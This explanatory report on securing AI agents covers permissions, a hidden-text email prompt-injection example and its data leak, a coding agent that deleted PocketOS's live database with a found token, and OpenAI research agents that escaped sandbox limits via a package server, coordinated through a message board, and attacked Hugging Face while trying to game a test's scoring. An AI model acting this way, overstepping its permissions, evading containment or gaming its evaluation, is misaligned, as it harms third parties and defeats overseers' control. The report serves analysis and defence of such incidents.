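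Other measures for protecting weights work less well against agents. Under a limit of 400 KB an hour, or about 111 bytes a second, sending out the trillion-weight model would take 143 years, but sending out a 200-byte password would take two seconds. An agent breaking into another company's systems needs to send only short commands and credentials. Stopping it depends on restricting which destinations it can reach and having somebody watch what it does. OpenAI's plan after the incident includes both, along with alarms for unusual volumes of data.

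A competency trap could form around weight security. A team that guards weights can count copies, approvals and gigabytes, and it gets better at controlling all three. If the weights stay safe, managers may keep funding and staffing these controls, while the people who look for distillation or dangerous behaviour get too little practice to show comparable results. The public record does not show that this has happened. Anthropic calls weights only one aspect of its security programme. RAND lists distillation among its 38 attacks and says its report leaves out the model's integrity and the misuse of legitimate access. The risk is that people will treat a company's level on RAND's scale as a grade for its security as a whole.

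### When the weights are public

Many developers choose to publish their weights. RAND excludes these models from its security levels because keeping one copy secret achieves nothing once anyone can download another. Open weights still need protection against tampering, so a company that downloads them should check that the file is the one the developer released and control who can replace it afterwards.

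Publishing a model's weights has advantages. Maor (2026), in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, says companies adopt open-weight models for lower costs, data privacy and greater control. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient records elsewhere, and no supplier can withdraw the model or change it without notice. Outside researchers can examine the weights, which helps them find faults that the developer missed. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Chinese developers have embraced open weights and that researchers think this is narrowing the gap with the United States.

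The main argument against publishing the weights of the most capable models is that nobody can undo it. Users can remove a model's safeguards by training it further, so Anthropic doubts that a model with published weights could pass its tests against misuse. OpenAI could withdraw its research models in July because it controlled the copies. If it had published them, it could have warned people about their behaviour but not stopped anyone from running them.

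This argument depends on what a model can do, so it does not justify secrecy for every model. RAND likewise says developers should decide whether to publish a model by asking if its risks justify controlling access to it. A developer may have good commercial reasons to keep a fairly harmless model secret, but its security team should spend less on protecting that model than on protecting one that could help somebody build a weapon.

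## Why do permissions designed for people and programs fit agents badly?

What an agent can do depends on its permissions, so a company can keep a model's weights secure and still let the running model delete a database. Security teams have long practice in granting permissions to employees and programs. They can give employees fairly broad access because people usually know what they shouldn't do with it, and programs broad access because the code fixes what they will do. But teams can't count on an agent to have an employee's judgment, and its code doesn't fix what it will do.

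### How companies grant access

An employee's access normally follows from their role, so someone in accounts can enter payments and someone in sales can't. Training covers how to use the access, and once or twice a year a manager removes what the person no longer needs. Even so, employees often have more access than they need. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Security Teams Can Manage Agentic AI Risks* says that when somebody joins, copying an existing set of permissions is simpler than working out the minimum, and argues that copying works because people understand context. An employee who could open the salary folder usually leaves it alone, or at least knows that opening it could get them fired.

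A program gets a service account, which belongs to the software rather than to a person. It logs in with a key or token, a long string of characters often kept in a file. The key may stay valid for years, because replacing it could break the program. A backup script runs only the commands in its code, so a key that lets it delete files as well as copy them poses little risk as long as the code contains no delete command and nobody steals the key.

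| What an agent does | What employee access assumes | What program access assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses its own steps | People know which permitted actions are out of bounds | The code determines which rights the program uses |
| Reads text from strangers | Staff can usually tell a customer's request from a manager's order | Input changes the data but not the steps |
| Combines rights | A person notices when a combination looks wrong | Each account does one known job |
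| Passes work to other agents | A named person answers for what they delegate | Engineers know in advance which programs call which |

People and programs sometimes break these assumptions too, as when staff fall for fraudulent emails or SQL injection changes what a program does, but security teams know these failures well. Michael Scott, head of security at the data company Immuta, told Zorz (2026), in *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, that employees accumulate excess access gradually, which teams know how to spot even if they don't always fix it. An agent, however, may work for several employees with different permissions, or create another agent to do part of a task. Somebody then has to decide what the new agent may do, which nobody considered when the company deployed the original one.

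### Three harmless-looking permissions

Suppose an office manager sets up an agent to answer routine enquiries and gives it permission to read the mailbox, read the company's shared files and send mail. A reviewer who considers each permission separately will find little to object to, since any human assistant would have all three.

A stranger then emails to ask about delivery times. The email also contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to attach the latest customer list. If the agent follows it, it searches the files, opens the list and attaches it to the reply. The agent has used only permissions the manager granted, and the reply looks like an ordinary answer to an enquiry in the mail log.

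| Permissions | What the stranger's message could achieve |
|---|---|
| Read mail, read files | Distort what the agent tells the manager |
| Read files, send mail | Nothing, because the agent never reads the message |
| Read mail, send mail | Get other messages in the mailbox sent out |
| All three | Get any file the agent can open sent out |

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for this combination of private data, strangers' text and a way to send data out. A mailbox contains both private data and strangers' text, so an agent that can both read and send mail is risky even without access to the files.

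Checking combinations of permissions one by one soon becomes impractical. A reviewer who checks an agent's 20 permissions individually makes 20 decisions, but those permissions form 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. A quicker method is to mark which permissions let in text from strangers, which reach private data and which can send data out, and then look for agents that have all three kinds.

The manager could let the agent write drafts but not send them. Checking 60 replies a day at 20 seconds each would take 20 minutes, and a manager who has approved several hundred good drafts may stop reading them closely. David C's privilege-drop rule would also prevent the leak.

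### The deletion at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings. PocketOS and its cloud provider both published accounts. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* about 30 hours after the deletion. He says the agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and that it was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers test changes away from the live system.

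The agent found that some credentials did not match and tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the cloud provider. It searched for a token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume with a single command. The volume held the live database. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says nothing warned PocketOS that the token could also delete volumes. Abdelwahab confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, that the token gave access to the whole account and that nobody had told the agent to delete a database.

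Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a safer token. Crane wrote that Railway had no tokens with narrower permissions. Abdelwahab says it had tokens limited to a single project or environment, but admits that the process for creating a token did not make this choice obvious. Abdelwahab describes these tokens as limiting where the holder can act, but not which operations it can perform there. A token created to manage the live system's domains might therefore still have let its holder delete the live database.

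Crane also believed that the newest usable backup was three months old. Railway later recovered all the data. Before then, rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived on Saturday morning to collect cars, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Written rules did not prevent the deletion. Crane says that Cursor's instructions and PocketOS's project rules both prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless asked. The agent later listed the rules it had broken, which Crane calls a confession. The list is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model composes such an explanation after the event. Crane concludes that rules in a prompt are only advice and that the provider's software has to enforce them. This conclusion doesn't depend on the confession.

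Railway already had a safeguard against this kind of mistake, but only on its website, where it expected people to make it. Someone who deleted a volume there had 48 hours to undo it. A deletion command sent through the API, the interface that programs use, took effect at once, because Railway had built the API for scripts whose authors had already decided what they should do. The agent made the kind of mistake a person makes through the interface meant for programs. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

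Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's newer connector for AI tools, which issues short-lived tokens for projects that the user selects. The post's claim that the connector's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong. An agent could still use a permitted tool on the wrong thing, and the agent at PocketOS bypassed Railway's safer routes by using an old token it found on disk.

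### The theft of Drift's tokens

Thieves can also misuse an AI product's permissions without the AI doing anything. Drift, a chatbot from the sales software company Salesloft, answered visitors on many companies' websites. It connected to those companies' Salesforce customer databases through OAuth, a standard that lets one application use another with a token instead of a password. According to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, Salesloft confirmed that intruders had been in its development platform between March and June 2025 and had stolen these tokens. From 8 to 18 August, they used the tokens to copy data from Salesforce. The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025) reports that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

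The internet company Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account of its losses. The intruder logged in with the chatbot's credential on 12 August and spent hours over the next few days finding out what the database contained. On 17 August the intruder exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide it. Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs, but only after Salesforce and Salesloft alerted it on 23 August. According to Krebs on Security (2025), Salesloft had told customers on 20 August to reconnect the application without mentioning the stolen tokens.

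Cloudflare used Drift to let visitors to its website contact it, which hardly seems to require permission to export every support case. The stolen text contained 104 Cloudflare API tokens, so the theft of one credential exposed many more. Cloudflare replaced all the tokens and found no sign that anyone had misused them.

Cloudflare now replaces the secrets for its Salesforce connections every week. It advises other companies to give vendors the least access they need and to limit which internet addresses vendors can log in from. If the thieves had all the tokens by June, weekly replacement would have made those tokens useless by August, unless the thieves could also steal the new ones.

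### Do agents only inherit old risks?

Some security writers say that agents add no risk of their own. Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, argues that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. Centric Consulting's *AI Agents Aren’t Creating Security Problems, They’re Revealing Them* traces that access to companies copying permissions from one employee to the next, people keeping old access when they change roles, and nobody reviewing files that were meant to be shared only temporarily. Employees rarely came across the exposed files, but an agent can bring them up immediately in a search.

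The Drift theft fits this view because the chatbot was not involved and because any ordinary program with the same token would have exposed the same data.

The PocketOS incident fits this pattern only partly. The overpowered token and the missing delay were old flaws, and fixing either could have prevented the loss or made it easy to reverse. But a script would have used the token only for web domains. An engineer who ran into mismatched credentials in a test system could have searched unrelated files for a key and deleted a volume without checking what it held, though few would have. The token's excess permissions had been harmless until the agent used them to delete the volume, and PocketOS and its customers lost a weekend as a result.

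In the mail example, the agent has only the permissions its current work requires, so removing old access would not prevent the leak. The leak is possible because the agent has normal office permissions and may obey a stranger's email.

Even where agents only trigger old flaws, they can trigger them much more often. Suppose staff use a powerful key on the wrong system in one task out of 100,000. At 20,000 tasks a year, they would cause one such accident every five years. Agents with the same accident rate would cause ten a year if they did a million tasks. Centric Consulting grants part of this point when it says that AI can exploit old shortcuts "at machine speed". The inherited-risk view is useful for deciding what to fix first, but a company that has cleaned up its access lists still needs separate limits for agents.

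### User, service account or insider?

Companies currently classify agents in three main ways.

A company can treat an agent as an extension of its user, so that it logs in as that person and gets their rights. Nobody can then use the agent to open a file they couldn't open themselves, and the company has no new accounts to manage. But an agent that only has to book a meeting also gets access to everything else its user can reach, and the logs may not show which of the two acted. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* surveyed 228 respondents and found that organizations often can't tell the two apart. Aembit, a company that sells access controls for software, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Scott argues that an agent should get less trust than its user, because it may find ways of doing a task that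 nobody anticipated when granting the access.

If an agent has its own **service account**, a company can narrow its rights, follow its actions and shut it off without locking out an employee. However, companies are used to giving service accounts broad, lasting rights, which are tolerable only if the program never changes its behaviour. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* found that 21% of organisations govern agents' access through shared credentials or service accounts with broad permissions. If several agents share an account, the company also cannot tell them apart.

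In October 2026, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* that companies should treat models as insiders, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or come under someone else's control, whether or not it is malicious. He argues that companies should therefore give models an identity, limit their privileges, log what they do and contain them. The controls must sit outside the model, no model should check its own work, and an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. Microsoft sells both agents and the software that manages their access, so it gains if companies agree, but Nadella's argument doesn't depend on its products.

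The insider category fits agents best because it covers both the mistake at PocketOS and the hijacking in the mail example. A company doesn't have to decide whether the model means harm before limiting what it can do. Nadella adds that companies already have decades of practice with powerful insiders.

Companies control employees partly through background checks, colleagues who notice odd behaviour and the fear of dismissal, none of which works on an agent. Agents running the same model might also all make the same mistake at once, which employees rarely do. Agents can act faster than security teams respond. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of 600 security chiefs by the security company Trellix, in which detecting and responding to the risk from agents took 15 hours on average. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database in nine seconds, too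 fast for an emergency stop. Only a limit set in advance, or a delay before the deletion took effect, could have saved it.

The PocketOS case also shows a gap in all three classifications. They cover the rights a company deliberately gives an agent, but this agent used a token that nobody had given it. Choosing a category can't protect a company until someone removes stray credentials from the places where its agents work.

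### How much authority have companies handed over?

The most quoted figures of autumn 2026 come from a survey by Illumio, a company that sells network segmentation, which divides a network so that an intruder or agent in one part can't easily reach the rest. Illumio surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*). *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. While 84% said they could see how AI reaches their data and systems, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

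If both figures cover all respondents, at least 21% of them (70 + 51 − 100) have handed over decisions that used to need approval and also can't confirm that they can audit everything an agent does. The share could be as high as 51%.

In the 70% figure, a company that has delegated one minor decision counts the same as one that lets agents change live systems, so the figure does not mean that agents usually act without human approval at 70% of companies. Only 29% were comfortable with AI deploying code unsupervised, and 26% with AI granting or revoking access. *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a different survey, which found that 77% of companies hesitate to let AI act without human approval. This is consistent with the 70% figure, since a company may hesitate over most decisions and still have delegated some.

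Illumio also found that 76% had experienced at least one AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year. The most common, at 35%, was a recommendation that would have created a risk if followed. About a quarter said AI had produced or triggered an unauthorised action, and a similar share said it had reached data it shouldn't have. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a higher figure from the research firm EMA, though acting outside an intended scope may be harmless. All these numbers depend on what respondents noticed, and companies that can't audit their agents will have missed some incidents.

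In the Illumio survey, 82% agreed that agents need fundamentally different controls from traditional software, but only 25% chose an explicit list of permitted actions as one of their two main controls, the lowest share for any option. Because respondents could name only two, some of the others may also use such lists. Raghu Nandakumara, an Illumio executive, told Zorz that it is hard to say what a new agent should be allowed to do, and that nobody wants to disrupt the workflow that made it useful. Companies therefore plan to tighten its permissions once they understand it better, but "that day rarely comes". Leaving broad access in place could become the same kind of competency trap that a prompt-injection filter can cause, but the survey did not ask companies why they do it.

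### NIST's work on agent identity

Common standards could make narrower permissions easier to set up. In February 2026 NIST's cybersecurity centre released a draft paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, the centre asks how organisations should identify agents, verify their identity and control what they do, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. The centre proposes to build a demonstration from products already on the market and turn it into a practical guide, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*.

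The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST has since published a summary of them, and its *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* says the agency will release further material and review feedback on a rolling basis.

Building on existing products should give companies something they can use fairly soon. Separate identities would help most with the problems the Cloud Security Alliance and Okta found, where agents share accounts or act under a person's name. They would not stop the leak in the mail example, because that agent could log in under its own name and use only rights the office manager had deliberately given it. Preventing the leak requires checking where the customer list is going.

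## Why did OpenAI's early warnings not stop the July 2026 intrusion?

In the summer of 2026, many of OpenAI's research agents were supposed to use the internet only to install software packages, and to stay isolated from one another. Between late May and early July, OpenAI's staff noticed at least three times that agents were breaking these limits, and each time the work continued or soon resumed. According to OpenAI's account, several groups each saw part of the problem and treated it as something familiar. The leaders who handled the July incident did not know what others had already found.

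### The test and its package server

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI runs such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs, and turns off some of the usual ones so that the results reflect what the model can do. Each agent works in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer.

Agents often need software packages, which programmers normally download from public sites. OpenAI instead ran a package server, JFrog's Artifactory, inside its research environment. Agents fetched packages from Artifactory, which fetched them from the internet. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but they could all reach a server that did.

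### What staff saw

The trouble began in training runs, before the ExploitGym tests. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note on Artifactory, the package server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report describes what happened next.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
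|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | OpenAI has not said |
| 27 June | An alert about scanning inside the research network, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Artifactory failed, and responders then found that somebody or something had gained administrator control of it | They opened a security incident, took the server offline and rebuilt it |
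| 7 July | No new warning | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's public notice of an intrusion, published the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity involving Artifactory accounts | Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and found the link to its own models |

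From 8 July the agents got past the rebuilt controls, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems.

Some press accounts merge the earlier events. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, writes that OpenAI saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation run. According to the technical report, the May incidents happened mostly in training, and OpenAI did not decide to let an evaluation run until 27 June. The headline also goes further than OpenAI did. OpenAI wrote in the report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and changed "could" to "should" in a blog post published the same day. It did not say in either that an earlier response would have prevented the breach. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, more accurately says that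 OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs.

### Who knew about the message board?

The responders on 27 June found that the ExploitGym agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. Their description was nearly right, but it had not reached the leaders of the 5 July response. Those leaders did not know the message board existed, and OpenAI says the significance of the agents' messages was "not apparent" to them.

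The common explanation for such failures is that safety researchers and security staff don't talk to each other. That may be what happened with the May sighting, but OpenAI has not said whether the team that made it worked on research, safety or security, or whom it told. The explanation fits June less well, because a cybersecurity tool raised the alert and incident responders investigated it. In that case, the information apparently didn't get from on-call security staff to security leaders.

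Weekend staffing may have contributed. 27 June was a Saturday, and responders discovered the compromised server on the Sunday of the Independence Day weekend. OpenAI has not said how many people were on duty or how one shift passed its findings to the next.

The May sighting could also have looked like a familiar research problem. Models in training often cheat, for example by finding an answer online instead of working it out, and OpenAI calls this "reward hacking". OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the cases it has observed. An agent that looks for a missing file in the wrong place resembles these cases, and researchers who had fixed many of them could easily have seen it as one more to fix. This is a guess, since OpenAI has published nothing on the team's reasoning.

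### A supporting service or a boundary?

OpenAI relied on the sandbox to contain its agents and treated Artifactory, the package server, as a support service. It wanted the server to let agents install the packages they needed, reduce direct contact with outside sites and make the system more reliable. In its first public statement, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*, OpenAI (2026) called the environment "highly isolated" and, in the same sentence, described the package server as a proxy. A proxy forwards requests to the outside world, so the sandboxes' isolation depended on the proxy's security.

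The agents' isolation from each other also depended on Artifactory. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents could notice what others were installing because the server does not separate its users' activity. OpenAI meant these agents to work alone, but separate sandboxes could not ensure that while they all used one server.

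A team can spot this kind of mistake by asking what an agent could reach if a given service failed. If Artifactory failed, an agent could reach the internet and the other agents, which the sandbox was meant to prevent. A service like that needs the same protection as the sandbox, including its own alarms and a second barrier behind it.

After 5 July, OpenAI treated the server more like a boundary. It restricted the requests agents could send, and three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. But agents could still use the server, which could still fetch things from the internet. Agents were on the internet again less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online. OpenAI removed Artifactory from this environment only after tracing the Hugging Face attack to its own models.

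OpenAI says that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents used flaws nobody knew about. This is a fair response to claims that an engineer was careless, but a weaker defence of the design, because a team that tests models' ability to find unknown flaws should expect them to find some.

### One credential for many agents

Many research workloads used the same credential to log in to Artifactory, which OpenAI says was by design. Sharing the credential so widely suggests that OpenAI considered it low-risk, though the company has never said so. The choice is easy to understand, because the credential was meant to let agents download packages.

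However, the shared credential also let agents build the first message board without exploiting any flaw. Sharing it made them harder to tell apart, even though OpenAI lists poor attribution among the risks its network controls were supposed to address. On 26 June, the agents also used the credential as their starting point for gaining administrator rights over the server.

Like the token at PocketOS, this credential carried permissions that would have been harmless in a script but were risky when given to an agent. OpenAI gave it to agents it was training to be persistent, and later to agents assigned to break into software.

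Responders rightly removed the shared credential from new research workloads on 5 and 6 July, but on 8 July agents set up a new message board without it.

### An alert with an innocent explanation

A cybersecurity test is supposed to produce activity that looks like an attack. When the responders traced the 27 June alert to ExploitGym, they had a true and reassuring explanation for the scanning, but not for the rest of what they had found.

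An invented example shows the difference. Suppose that 2% of such tests will go on to reach systems outside the test. Scanning occurs in 95% of those and in 80% of the tests that stay inside. An alert about scanning then raises the chance that a test will get out only from 2% to 2.4%, so responders could reasonably let it continue. Now suppose they also find agents passing messages through a package server and using it to reach other parts of the network. If this happens in half of the tests that get out and in 1% of the others, the chance jumps to 55%. (The calculation treats the two signs as independent.)

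The responders knew that the activity came from a test, but they also needed to know which systems the test was allowed to access. If ExploitGym had come with a list of permitted targets, the company's own package server would presumably not have been on it, and the on-call staff would have had a clear reason to stop the run.

These responders investigated and found the right cause, unlike the analysts in the earlier invented example who closed every alert as "test traffic" without looking. More investigation of the same kind would not have changed the outcome, because the responders already had the important facts.

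Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) says the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. The remark is about politics and law, but it also applies within a company. OpenAI's responders would surely have cut off the same activity if it had come from an unknown outside address.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the on-call staff weighed against stopping. They may have thought the agents were still safely inside the research network, or been reluctant to throw away an expensive run. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains none of its employees' reasoning. This is a serious gap, because the report establishes what staff decided on 27 June but not why.

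### A compromised server or a misbehaving model?

The 5 July response was fast and, for an ordinary intrusion, sound. Responders found an unauthorised administrator account, along with add-ons and changed settings. They took the server offline the same day, kept its storage as evidence, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had identified. A rebuilt server was running early the next morning, and OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog.

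Closing the route and revoking credentials normally shuts an intruder out. Here the intruders were agents, the server's intended users. When OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, it gave agents access to the server again, and they were back on the internet within about a day.

Rebuilding the server also left the models unchanged, although it cleared the message board as a side effect. OpenAI had trained its internal research model while the board and the route to the internet existed. When it later reviewed one of that model's training runs, it found that probing of off-limits systems had increased during the run and that unauthorised communication between agents had become more serious. A security team can restore a server from a clean copy, but removing a habit that a model has picked up in training takes different people and much more time. OpenAI says that at the time of the restart it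 did not yet understand what these events implied for containment or alignment.

In the technical report, OpenAI says that agents' behaviour can take new forms that "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". The events of 5 July fit this description well, because responders needed to repair a server and also ask why a model had attacked it, and an ordinary security procedure covers only the repair.

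The statement is less convincing about the two earlier warnings. Going online against the rules and entering systems without permission are among the oldest categories security teams have. If an employee had done either, the security team could have suspended their account without needing a new category.

Stopping the run on 27 June would probably only have delayed the attack unless somebody had also asked why the agents kept breaking out. On 5 July OpenAI took the package server offline, which was more disruptive than stopping one run, and the attack still followed.

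### Asking as a customer

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. It described an attacker that ran thousands of actions from short-lived sandboxes, using software that seemed built for security research. It said it did not know which model was involved. OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, contacted the company the next day to ask about OpenAI's own data.

Companies routinely make this check when a supplier reports a breach, on the assumption that they may be victims. The announcement also described something much like OpenAI's tests. Someone who knew what responders had found on 27 June and 5 July might have asked whether OpenAI's agents were responsible. According to OpenAI, nobody made the connection for another three days.

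At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory accounts. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. That day, agents also gained administrator control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers. OpenAI still had no reason to connect the alert to Hugging Face.

OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion partly by luck. On 20 July, nine days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with the intrusion, and had also come across the name of OpenAI's package server in its investigation. Willison calls this exchange a favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

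In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true of the 19 July alert, but readers could easily have thought that OpenAI had caught the attack on Hugging Face by itself. The statement did not mention the warnings in May and June or the compromise on 5 July. OpenAI first disclosed the message board on 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference.

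### How Hugging Face detected the attack

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company detected the intrusion largely with AI. A language model separates real signals from noise in the company's security alerts, and Hugging Face says combining several of these signals exposed the attack. Its security team cut off the agents' network access on 13 July, about two and a half days after the agents first got in.

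Hugging Face's fuller account, published in late July, is less flattering. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that several security tools had produced signals during the attack, but nobody had prioritized the alerts highly enough or connected them in time. The two accounts are compatible if Hugging Face combined the signals late. SANS, a security training company, adds that each early probe was too minor to trigger an escalation. The volume of activity also made the alerts harder to handle. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions and, according to Fortune (2026), said most of them had failed.

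Hugging Face had made some mistakes like OpenAI's. An old configuration error had given one of its shared system accounts far more power than intended, and the agents used that account to take control of several clusters. Much of the intrusion took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

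The two companies drew different conclusions from the evidence they pieced together. Hugging Face had no harmless explanation for strangers on its servers, so it treated them as attackers, brought in forensic specialists and told the police. OpenAI's responders knew much more about where the activity came from, and in June that knowledge gave them a reason to let it continue. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because Hugging Face was responding to a break-in, while OpenAI's staff in June were dealing only with agents roaming the company's own network. Both companies' accounts are also self-reported.

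### What the outside investigators checked

OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. The groups published their assessment on 26 August. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files to the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

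The investigators did not judge OpenAI's response. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover the effectiveness of its safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. Nearly all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later. Their work therefore neither supports nor contradicts OpenAI's account of who knew what in May and June.

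They found that the agents tried hard to fool the software that scored the test but rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. The agents' messages and written reasoning openly described what they were doing, so hidden intentions do not explain why the warnings to staff failed. However, OpenAI's software for monitoring a model's reasoning was not running on these tests.

The investigators also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers themselves. Hugging Face had inferred that they wanted to steal the solutions, and OpenAI said much the same in its first statement. Staff who had tried to predict the agents' next move from where the answers were would have been watching for the wrong thing.

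OpenAI could remove non-public information from the assessment. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000. It has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations into the worst incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Such an investigation could examine the decisions made in May and June, which METR's assessment left out.

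### The employees' emails

In late September the New York Times reported a warning that does not appear in OpenAI's account. Months before the attack, two employees had emailed top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could come out on time, according to the passage reproduced in Marcus (2026), *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. The employees say the company added no safeguards.

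According to a summary of the article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视* (2026), staff told the newspaper that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, make many of the daily security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, is not deeply involved. Outside researchers said that OpenAI had at first dismissed their reports of flaws that exposed staff messages and users' chats.

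Reporters saw the emails, so the employees almost certainly gave the warning. Only the employees say that nothing changed afterwards. If they are right, some executives understood a general warning and put the release schedule first, which is a different failure from misreading an alert. That failure does not explain the decision on 27 June. Nobody has published evidence that release dates influenced the on-call staff. The model that led the attack was never meant for release, though OpenAI was also testing GPT-5.6 Sol, which it did release.

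### Judging the warnings afterwards

OpenAI's staff had to judge each alert without knowing what would follow. Even one of the METR and Redwood specialists who investigated the attack wrote in Planned Obsolescence that it had come as a surprise. Forlini (2026) fairly concludes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate, but hindsight makes it easy to overstate how obvious each warning was.

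OpenAI's response to the 5 July compromise is the hardest to excuse. By then responders had proof that something in the research environment had taken control of a shared server, and eight days earlier colleagues had traced similar activity to a particular test. Given what OpenAI as a whole already knew, restarting the tests two days after the compromise was a poor decision. The leaders who handled the incident can say that nobody had told them about the message board, which puts much of the blame on how OpenAI passed on information rather than on their judgement.

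Nearly all the evidence about these decisions comes from OpenAI, which has a reputation to protect and could face legal claims. Its sequence of events is more believable because it published facts that embarrass it, including the advice not to stop the June run. The company says it is still reviewing how it handled the early signs. It has not said how many alerts its cybersecurity tests had set off before 27 June, or how many of those turned out to be harmless. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether the on-call staff dismissed a rare warning or the latest of many similar ones.

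## Why did safety reviews concentrate on public release?

The model that led the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. By then, safety teams at AI companies had built much of their routine around releases. They tested a model, judged how dangerous it was, added safeguards and then let customers use it. This order makes sense when the danger comes mainly from customers, but it gives less protection while a model is being trained or tested, or is available only to staff.

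### Testing a product before selling it

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for safety standards, recommended a public policy under which developers would assess a model's risks before deployment, let outsiders examine its behaviour, use the results to make deployment decisions, and respond to what they learned afterwards. OpenAI follows a similar order, running tests such as ExploitGym before a public release, according to its technical report on the July incident.

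Other industries also test products before selling them. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) cites crash tests for cars, choking tests for toys and clinical trials for medical devices, where the main risk is to the customer. Chatbots fitted this pattern fairly well. A model that only answers questions does little harm until someone asks it for something harmful, and millions of strangers are more likely to do that than a company's own staff. Release was also a convenient time for a review, because the developer had a finished version to test and somebody had to approve the launch.

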